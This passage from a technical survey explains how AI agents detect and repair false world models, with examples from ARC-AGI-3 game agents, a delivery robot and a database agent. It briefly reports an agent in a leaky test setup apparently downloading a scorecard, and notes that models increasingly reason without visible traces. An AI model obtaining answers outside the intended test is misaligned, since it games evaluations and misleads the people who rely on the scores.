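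Ni and colleagues saw this pattern when they had a language model choose among up to 32 sets of orders. When the other players' orders were hidden, adding candidates raised the predicted gain of the chosen set but not the gain in the real game. Adding candidates did help when the model knew those orders.

An evaluator can tell the two sources apart by having the agent carry out some randomly chosen plans. If the gap disappears for these plans, the model is noisy and the selection causes the optimism. If the gap remains, the model is too optimistic in general.

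The gap reveals little about pessimism, because an agent rarely carries out plans it undervalues. It is also zero for agents with self-confirming beliefs, such as the delivery robot and the overconfident agent at its steady state.

### Reading what the agent writes

An agent's actions often have several possible explanations. Liu and colleagues, who studied people and agents playing ARC-AGI-3, point out that a player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or sticking to a false belief. The player's stated reasoning can show which, and it can also reveal a self-confirming belief without any experiment. If the robot writes "the beep opened the door", an evaluator who knows about the sensor can see the mistake after one delivery.

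The evaluator has to tell beliefs from guesses. In the winning runs that Liu and colleagues examined, agents had not worked out a level's goal on 83 occasions, and on 79 of these they named at least one candidate goal. Counting each candidate as a belief would make the agents look wrong far more often than they were.

Reading an agent's reasoning also fails when the agent does not write down the belief, or when the text does not reflect what produced the action. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Written reasoning with no visible errors is therefore weak evidence that an agent's model is right. A false explanation is more useful, even if the agent never relied on it, because it gives the evaluator a specific step to remove in the next trial.

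## Correcting a wrong model

If an agent's false belief is stored as a line of text or code, someone can rewrite it, and several agents built in 2026 rewrite such lines themselves while they work. If the belief is spread across a neural network's weights, the usual remedy is to retrain the network on better-chosen data.

### The repair loop

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO 3*, describe an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 games by repeating these steps:

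1. It writes down the rules of the game in plain language, as far as it can guess them, and notes what it doesn't know.
2. It turns the rules into a Python program that predicts the next screen from the history so far and an action.
3. It runs a *replay check*: it feeds every recorded action to the program and compares each prediction with the recorded screen. All 64 × 64 cells have to match.
4. It uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that should win the level.
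5. It carries out the sequence one action at a time.
6. It stops at the first screen that differs from the prediction, works out whether a rule or only the code is at fault, and revises it.

The revised program has to reproduce the whole record, so the agent can't explain the latest surprise by reintroducing an older error. The agent's underlying language model, which never changes, also checks whether the program implements the written rules, but this check is less exact than replaying the record.

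Opus 4.7's false theory of ka59 would probably have failed the replay check. If a click teleports the active character, the square it came from should be empty afterwards. If the click only switches control, both characters stay where they are, so the first click would show that the program is wrong. Memento 3, running on the newer Opus 5, cleared all seven levels of ka59 in 341 actions, compared with 730 for people. In a run on tr87, it wrote eleven versions of its rulebook and reversed its rule about the cursor because of evidence from later levels.

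Other agents use much the same loop. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, add a running tally of what each action has done to each type of object, which tells the agent where its knowledge is thin. Schema, which *Tycho* describes, also stops a planned sequence when a prediction fails, and it makes test moves designed to separate rival explanations. These are their scores on the 25 public games:

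| Agent | Language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4 |
| OPINE-World | GPT-5.5 | 84.3 |
| Schema | Claude Opus 4.8, with weak games rerun on Claude Fable 5 | 98.98 |
| Memento 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 |

The table doesn't show which design is best. Schema's developers reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better of the two runs, which can only raise the total. The systems also used different language models. Memento 3 started from a much stronger one, Opus 5, which scored about 40 without such a loop, while OPINE-World used Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5.

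Developers can also tune an agent to the public games. Rodionov (2026) says in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* that he developed his first agent mostly on one of them, ls20. The games may also have been in the training data of language models released after March 2026. Agents with internet access can search for answers. When Rodionov audited runs from an early, leaky test setup, he found that in one run the agent appeared to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material, and he discarded the results from that setup. By late 2026, scores on the public games barely differed between designs. In an update to *Tycho*, four current models averaged at least 98.68 under every arrangement tested, including one with no executable model.

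### What each part contributes

The loop combines several ideas, and an agent might do as well with only some of them. In July, Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of one agent in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. The text version was required only to maintain a written description of the game. The program version also had to maintain code that simulated the game. The simplified version was also prompted regularly to replace special cases in that code with general rules. The checked version received the same prompts, plus a fixed code structure and tools for running replay checks. All four could write and run code at any time.

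| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. Prompts to simplify the program helped in three settings but not in the weakest, where the agent may not yet have had a model worth simplifying. The checked version scored highest in all four, but used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version.

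Rodionov warns against attributing the checked version's advantage to replay alone, because that version also had the fixed structure and the supplied tools. The smaller margins may also be luck, since each version played each game once. In the last row, the checked version scored 4.8 on a game where the text version scored 90.6. With 25 games, one such failure lowers the average by more than 3 points, which is larger than any gap in that row except the one between the checked version and the program version.

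Changing the language model and its reasoning effort mattered more than any of these parts. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version cleared all 183 levels and scored 96.0, while the checked version scored 98.8. A strong model can apparently do much of the checking without being instructed to.

A program can pass every check and still be a poor guide to action. *Tycho* compared ways of maintaining the program with Opus 4.8. The agent scored 83.1 when a failed check automatically triggered a repair and 88.5 when it chose when to request a program, even though the automatic repairs produced programs that reproduced observations much more accurately. The check tests whether the program predicts the next screen, and a program that does so perfectly may still contain the wrong goal. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) likewise finds, in a comparison of trained models,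 that more checking doesn't always mean more completed games.

### Two rules that fit the same history

If every wall an agent has seen is in column 7, the rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both predict every recorded screen correctly. Memento 3 uses this example to show that a replay check can't change the relative odds of programs that pass it. Zhao and colleagues have the language model prefer the simpler rulebook, which is a sensible guess but not evidence that it is right.

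Worse, the agent plans with the program it has chosen, so a false rule can become self-confirming.

*Algebraic World Model* reports two such errors. The researchers altered two levels of the game sc25 so that each was one unit of action budget short of being winnable, and had the agent prove that they could not be won. In all six runs it produced proofs that a computer verified, but two of them gave the wrong minimum budget for a win, 20 units instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36, because they were valid deductions from false rules. In one run the agent had not realised that growing onto a piece of fuel collects it. In the other, terrain had blocked a shot, and the agent wrongly concluded that shots have a limited range. Both rules made the game look harder than it was, so the agent never planned the moves that would have refuted them. The researchers then told it only that a win using fewer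 units existed, and it corrected each rule within four more attempts.

A system that knows one of its rules is false still has to find out which one. In a separate test, the researchers inserted one false rule into a reference model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a case where the model and the game differed. On one level, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. It succeeded in 29 when given a list of the rules that the proof had used, and in only one more when told which rule was false.

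Rare rules escape replay in another way. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had language models write programs for board games and tested each one on games played at random. A variant of one game included a tiebreak rule that decided only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of competent ones. A program without the rule could pass the test perfectly, yet a planner using it won 40 per cent of its games against an opponent with the true rules, where about 50 per cent would have been fair. If a fraction r of random games reveals a rule and the test uses N games, the expected harm is

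harm = cost of lacking the rule × (1 − r)^N

With r = 0.025, a test of 40 games misses the rule 36 per cent of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8 per cent of the time. Including games played by a competent planner reveals errors much faster. In another game that Aguilar Martín built, a faulty program passed 2,000 random games without error but failed as soon as one of them was replaced by a game from a trusted planner.

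### Choosing the action on which models disagree

An agent that keeps both box rules can settle the matter by finding a wall somewhere else and pushing a box at it. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a general measure of what such an experiment is worth. Write H for the uncertainty in a set of beliefs,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p runs over the probabilities of the rival models. The expected information from an action is then

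information(a) = H(now) − Σ P(y | a) × H(after seeing y)

where y runs over the possible results. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

Suppose every box so far has started in column 1, which allows a third explanation, that a box always slides six squares. The agent gives the wall rule a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The middle columns of this table show where the box would stop under each rule.

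| Push | Wall rule | Column 7 rule | Six-square rule | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From column 1 towards a wall in column 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 bits |
| From column 1 towards a wall in column 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 1 bit |
| From column 3 towards a wall in column 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1.5 bits |

The agent starts with 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so the push from column 3 removes all of it whatever the outcome. Repeating the familiar push gives the agent no new information, however often it succeeds.

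The measure also works when results are uncertain. The delivery robot that favours the beep by 4 to 1 has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A silent approach should remove 0.60 bits of that, and another beep removes none.

But an agent that maximised information would study useless details, such as the colour of the carpet. It would do better to weigh what the answer could change against what would be lost by running the experiment, as Rothschild's shop does when it decides whether to test another price. The information measure also covers only the models on the list. If friction stops the box, all three rules may be wrong, and the calculation won't show this.

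OPINE-World uses a cruder score that doesn't require a list of complete models. For each combination of object, action and context, it computes

priority = 1 − (count of the most common result) / (number of tries + 1)

A combination that the agent has never tried scores 1. One that has produced the same outcome in all nine tries scores 0.1, and one that has produced its usual outcome in six of ten tries scores 0.45. With Opus 4.8, removing the tally behind this score lowered the result on the public games from 78.4 to 58.2 and the number of completed games from 20 to 12.

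Courtis and colleagues also looked at why the two versions got different distances in nine of the games. In those games, the full agent discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both built almost everything they had seen into their programs (99.9 per cent for the full agent and 96.4 per cent for the reduced one). The reduced agent was therefore nearly as good at explaining evidence but much worse at finding it, and it repeated the same sequences of actions more than twice as often as the full agent. Random exploration was no substitute and often disrupted plans that would have worked.

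Memento 3 can keep several models at once. Each has its own rulebook and program, and all must reproduce the same history. Before each stretch of play, the agent groups the models by the plan they recommend, picks a group at random and follows its plan. A rival model can therefore influence what the agent sees next, but the agent doesn't specifically look for the most informative action.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with two models on wa30, the public game that takes people the most actions. The pair needed 597 actions, while a single model needed 899. The pair used fewer actions on eight of the nine levels, with the largest drop on level 5, from 245 to 106. They ran each version only once, on one game, so chance could explain a good part of the difference. Rodionov's checked agent, which keeps a single program and runs on a different language model, finished the same game in 645 actions.

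### Rules that can lose their authority

A rule can also be right when the agent learns it and wrong a month later. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built an agent whose rules have to earn permission to guide its actions and can lose it again. Each rule has the form

if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y follows

A new rule starts with no authority and gains some only after enough supporting evidence from different episodes, different objects and separate tests. The event that suggested the rule can't be enough by itself. When the agent finds a counterexample, it first narrows the rule to the cases that the evidence still supports. It suspends the rule if too little evidence remains, and retires it if repeated counterexamples leave none. The agent keeps the record, so later evidence can restore a suspended rule.

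Under one provision, when the agent acts on a rule and succeeds, that success doesn't count as new support for the rule. If a robot beeps during deliveries because it trusts a rule about beeping, a thousand successful deliveries would add no support for that rule.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, where it had to fetch a box from behind a locked door. Only one of three keys opened the door, and after 20 of the 40 episodes the correct key changed without warning. Two versions of the task also had odd rules, such as a box that can be lifted only while the door is shut. The table gives success rates before and after the switch. The fixed agent uses the same language model but no learned rules, and WorldEvolver is an earlier system that updates its memory when its predictions fail.

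| Task | Fixed agent | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only when the door is shut | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed push | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |
| Milder control version | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |

The control version is the fairest comparison, because an agent without the odd rules rarely succeeds at the other two. The first row rises after the switch partly because EvoBelief spent many early episodes on experiments. When Wang and colleagues removed the experiments, EvoBelief's success fell to the level of an agent with no learned rules.

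A learner can easily notice that a door needs a different key, because the old key stops working. If a change only makes a precaution unnecessary, the old rule keeps working and the learner sees no counterexample. Rules of the form "if A, then Y" cause a related problem. "If the robot beeps at the door, the door opens" is true even if the door would open without the beep, so testing that rule can't show that the beep is unnecessary. EvoBelief also runs an experiment only if no accepted rule already answers the question and the result could change a decision. A robot that has accepted the beeping rule might therefore never try the door without beeping until its speaker broke.

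### Retraining a learned model

A neural network has no single line that can be removed, so correcting it means changing its training data. If the data come only from an exploratory policy fixed in advance, the agent's plans will lead it into situations the data don't cover, especially those where the network is too optimistic. If the data come only from the agent's own behaviour, the network becomes accurate about what the agent does but remains inaccurate about everything else.

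In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell described a method that collects half of each round's new data with the agent's current policy and half with an exploratory one. The learner adds the new data to all the earlier data, retrains the model, and computes a new policy from it. "Agnostic" means the method doesn't assume the true model is among the candidates.

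Their guarantee compares the result with any other policy one might have preferred. Apart from a term that shrinks with more rounds, at least one of the policies produced along the way satisfies

shortfall ≤ planning error + K × c × ε

Here ε is the model's average error on the mixed data, and K grows with how far ahead the agent has to plan. The factor c measures how well the exploratory data cover the preferred policy. It is the largest ratio of how often a situation arises under that policy to how often it appears in the exploratory data.

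The half of the data that comes from the agent's own behavior exposes the model's mistakes about the current policy, which prevents the agent from overrating that policy. The exploratory half limits the model's mistakes about the alternative, so the agent doesn't underrate a better policy.

Suppose the best policy at the office door is always to approach silently, and the exploratory robot does so on 5 per cent of its approaches. Then c is 20, and a model with a small error on the mixed data can't be far wrong about silent approaches. If the exploratory robot always beeps, c is infinite and the guarantee is useless. The guarantee is also useless if no candidate model fits the data well, as with the monopolist's straight lines.

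Later work addressed problems the guarantee leaves open. A planner feeds a model's predictions back into the model, so small errors grow over long plans. Erik Talvitie showed in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that training a model to recover from its own mistaken predictions can matter more for planning than one-step accuracy. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Michael Janner and colleagues kept imagined sequences short and started them from states the agent had actually visited. In *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-Based RL* (2023), Anirudh Vemula and colleagues avoided solving a full planning problem each round and fitted the model to what matters for the value of decisions, an aim close to value equivalence.

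The idea works less well for programs that a language model writes. Aguilar Martín gave models from the GPT-5 family examples from the planner's own games, including some chosen to show the missing tiebreak rule. None of them inferred it. They only translated the rules they had been told into code. Adding the rule to the instructions worked better than adding examples. The game-playing agents do infer rules from observations, but they can also choose their next action and revise many times.

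### When every candidate is false

If a learner's candidate models are exact programs, it learns that all of them are false when the last one fails a replay of past observations. A learner with probabilistic candidates needs a separate test of fit, because Bayes' rule still ranks them even if they are all false.

Take the monopolist again, whose best line predicts average sales of 0.75 at a price of 3. At that price it actually sells 3 on average, and daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 1. It charges 3 on one day in twenty, so after 80 days it has about four such days. If the line were right, average sales over those days would typically be within about 0.5 of the prediction. They are likely to be about 2.25 above it, or 4.5 standard errors, which is far too large a gap to attribute to chance.

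The monopolist could then widen its set of hypotheses to include curves as well as straight lines, without collecting new data. A curve with one extra term passes through all three sales averages and immediately shows that a price of 1 earns the most.

The hard part is usually knowing which way to widen the agent's description. OPINE-World's games involve no chance, so if the same action on the same kind of object has different effects at different times, the description must be missing something. The system then looks for a feature that separates the cases, such as a neighbouring tile, and adds it to the description. Rodionov found a simpler method useful enough to restore. Once an agent has spent more than 50 further actions on a level and failed again, the controller prompts it to consider what evidence it has overlooked and what its model may lack. With GPT-5.5, the score rose from 74.8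 to 82.0, although the same version also introduced a faster game program. In an earlier run, which he discarded for technical reasons, the checked agent had spent 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61, which shows why he wanted the prompt.

The risk of widening the set of candidate models is that, with enough of them, one will fit any run of luck, as with the agent that had thirty rival models. New candidates therefore need to predict new data, not just explain the surprise that prompted them.

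Until a better candidate turns up, the agent still has to act. Economists call one way of hedging *robust control*. Instead of trusting a model's prediction q, the agent imagines an opponent who may replace it with another distribution p, at a price that rises with the distance between the two:

value of an action = minimum over p of [average payoff under p + D(p‖q) / λ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ measures how much the agent allows for its model being wrong. When λ is near zero, departures from the model are penalized so heavily that the agent acts as if the model were correct.

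Suppose the robot's model predicts that the worn door will open on 6 approaches in 10. A delivery earns 1 point, and handing the parcel to a porter always earns 0.5. With no worry (λ = 0), trying the door is worth 0.6, so the robot tries it. At λ = 0.5 the value falls to 0.54, and the robot still tries the door. At λ = 1 it falls to 0.48, so the robot calls the porter.

Lanzani's agents average this calculation over all their models and set λ by how badly the best model explains the past. He finds that their long-run attitudes can range from fully trusting their models to preparing for the worst case, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes them distrust their models and whether the true model is missing from their set.

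Hedging limits the damage from a wrong model but doesn't correct it. It can even keep the error in place, because a robot that calls the porter instead of trying the door collects no evidence about the door. An agent that hedges in its ordinary work still needs a separate allowance for experiments.

### Experiments that can't be undone

At worst, an experiment in a puzzle game wastes a few actions. An agent that manages a company's database may be unsure whether it has to shut the service down before every update. Testing this directly, by updating while the service is running, could destroy the data. If the agent estimates a 1 per cent chance of that and the data are worth £1 million, the test has an expected cost of £10,000. But the estimate comes from the same world model that is in doubt, so the agent shouldn't be the only judge of the risk.

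A learning system can often learn something without running the test. Old records may include a similar experiment that happened by accident, such as an update that someone once ran while the service was on. A simulator allows trials that would be unacceptable in reality. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) used one to repair a neural model that predicts the results of a robot's actions, by training it on what different actions do from the same starting point. The researchers then trained one policy in the original model and one in the repaired model, and ran each 50 times in each of four real scenes, without telling the operator which was which. The success rate was 46.0 per cent with the original model and 76.5 per cent with the repaired one. In the scene that required two steps in a row, it rose from 14 to 62 per cent.

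A simulator can correct an error only if its makers didn't share it. If an engineer builds a simulated office from the delivery robot's mistaken belief that beeping opens the door, the simulated door will stay shut until the robot beeps. A full copy of the real system is less likely to reproduce such errors, though a copied database may still behave differently from the original without its usual traffic.

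The next option is a trial that someone can reverse. The robot can approach silently and beep after five seconds if nothing happens. The database agent can update one small table after making a backup and confirming that it restores. Testing the backup matters because "this can be undone" is also a belief about how the environment responds, and it may be false.

Wang and colleagues suggest running any remaining live experiments under explicit risk limits or with human approval. They tested neither safeguard because all their environments were simulated. Approval will work poorly if the person sees only a record of successes, which gives no reason to allow any experiment. A useful request would include the rival models, their predictions, the worst plausible result and how to reverse it. The person may still refuse, sometimes rightly. If the possible gain is only a few minutes a night, an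 agent can reasonably keep an untested belief, provided its notes mark it as untested.

### Which remedies reach which errors

Each remedy works only on particular causes.

| What keeps the error in place | Remedies that reach it | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward strengthens whatever came before a success | Training tasks on which the wrong model fails; rewards for sound reasoning | A checker that can recognise unsound steps |
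| The agent avoids the action that would expose the error | Several models held in parallel; experiments on which they disagree; exploratory data in training | A safe way to try the action |
| The true model is not among the candidates | Tests of fit; new variables or rules; hedged decisions in the meantime | Somebody or something that proposes a better candidate |
| Acting on the model changes the data | Randomised access to the model; predictions for each possible action | A comparison group |
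| A false lesson stays in memory | Tests before the agent stores it; replay against the full record; rules that can lose authority | Evidence that contradicts the lesson |
| The agent loses the evidence against a belief | A complete record that every revised model has to reproduce | Storage and computing time |
| The error has not yet cost anything | Trials without the credited step; altered goals and conditions in a copy of the environment | A good guess about what may change |
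| Evaluators count only successes | Predictions recorded before each action; sequential monitoring | Situations in which the prediction can fail |
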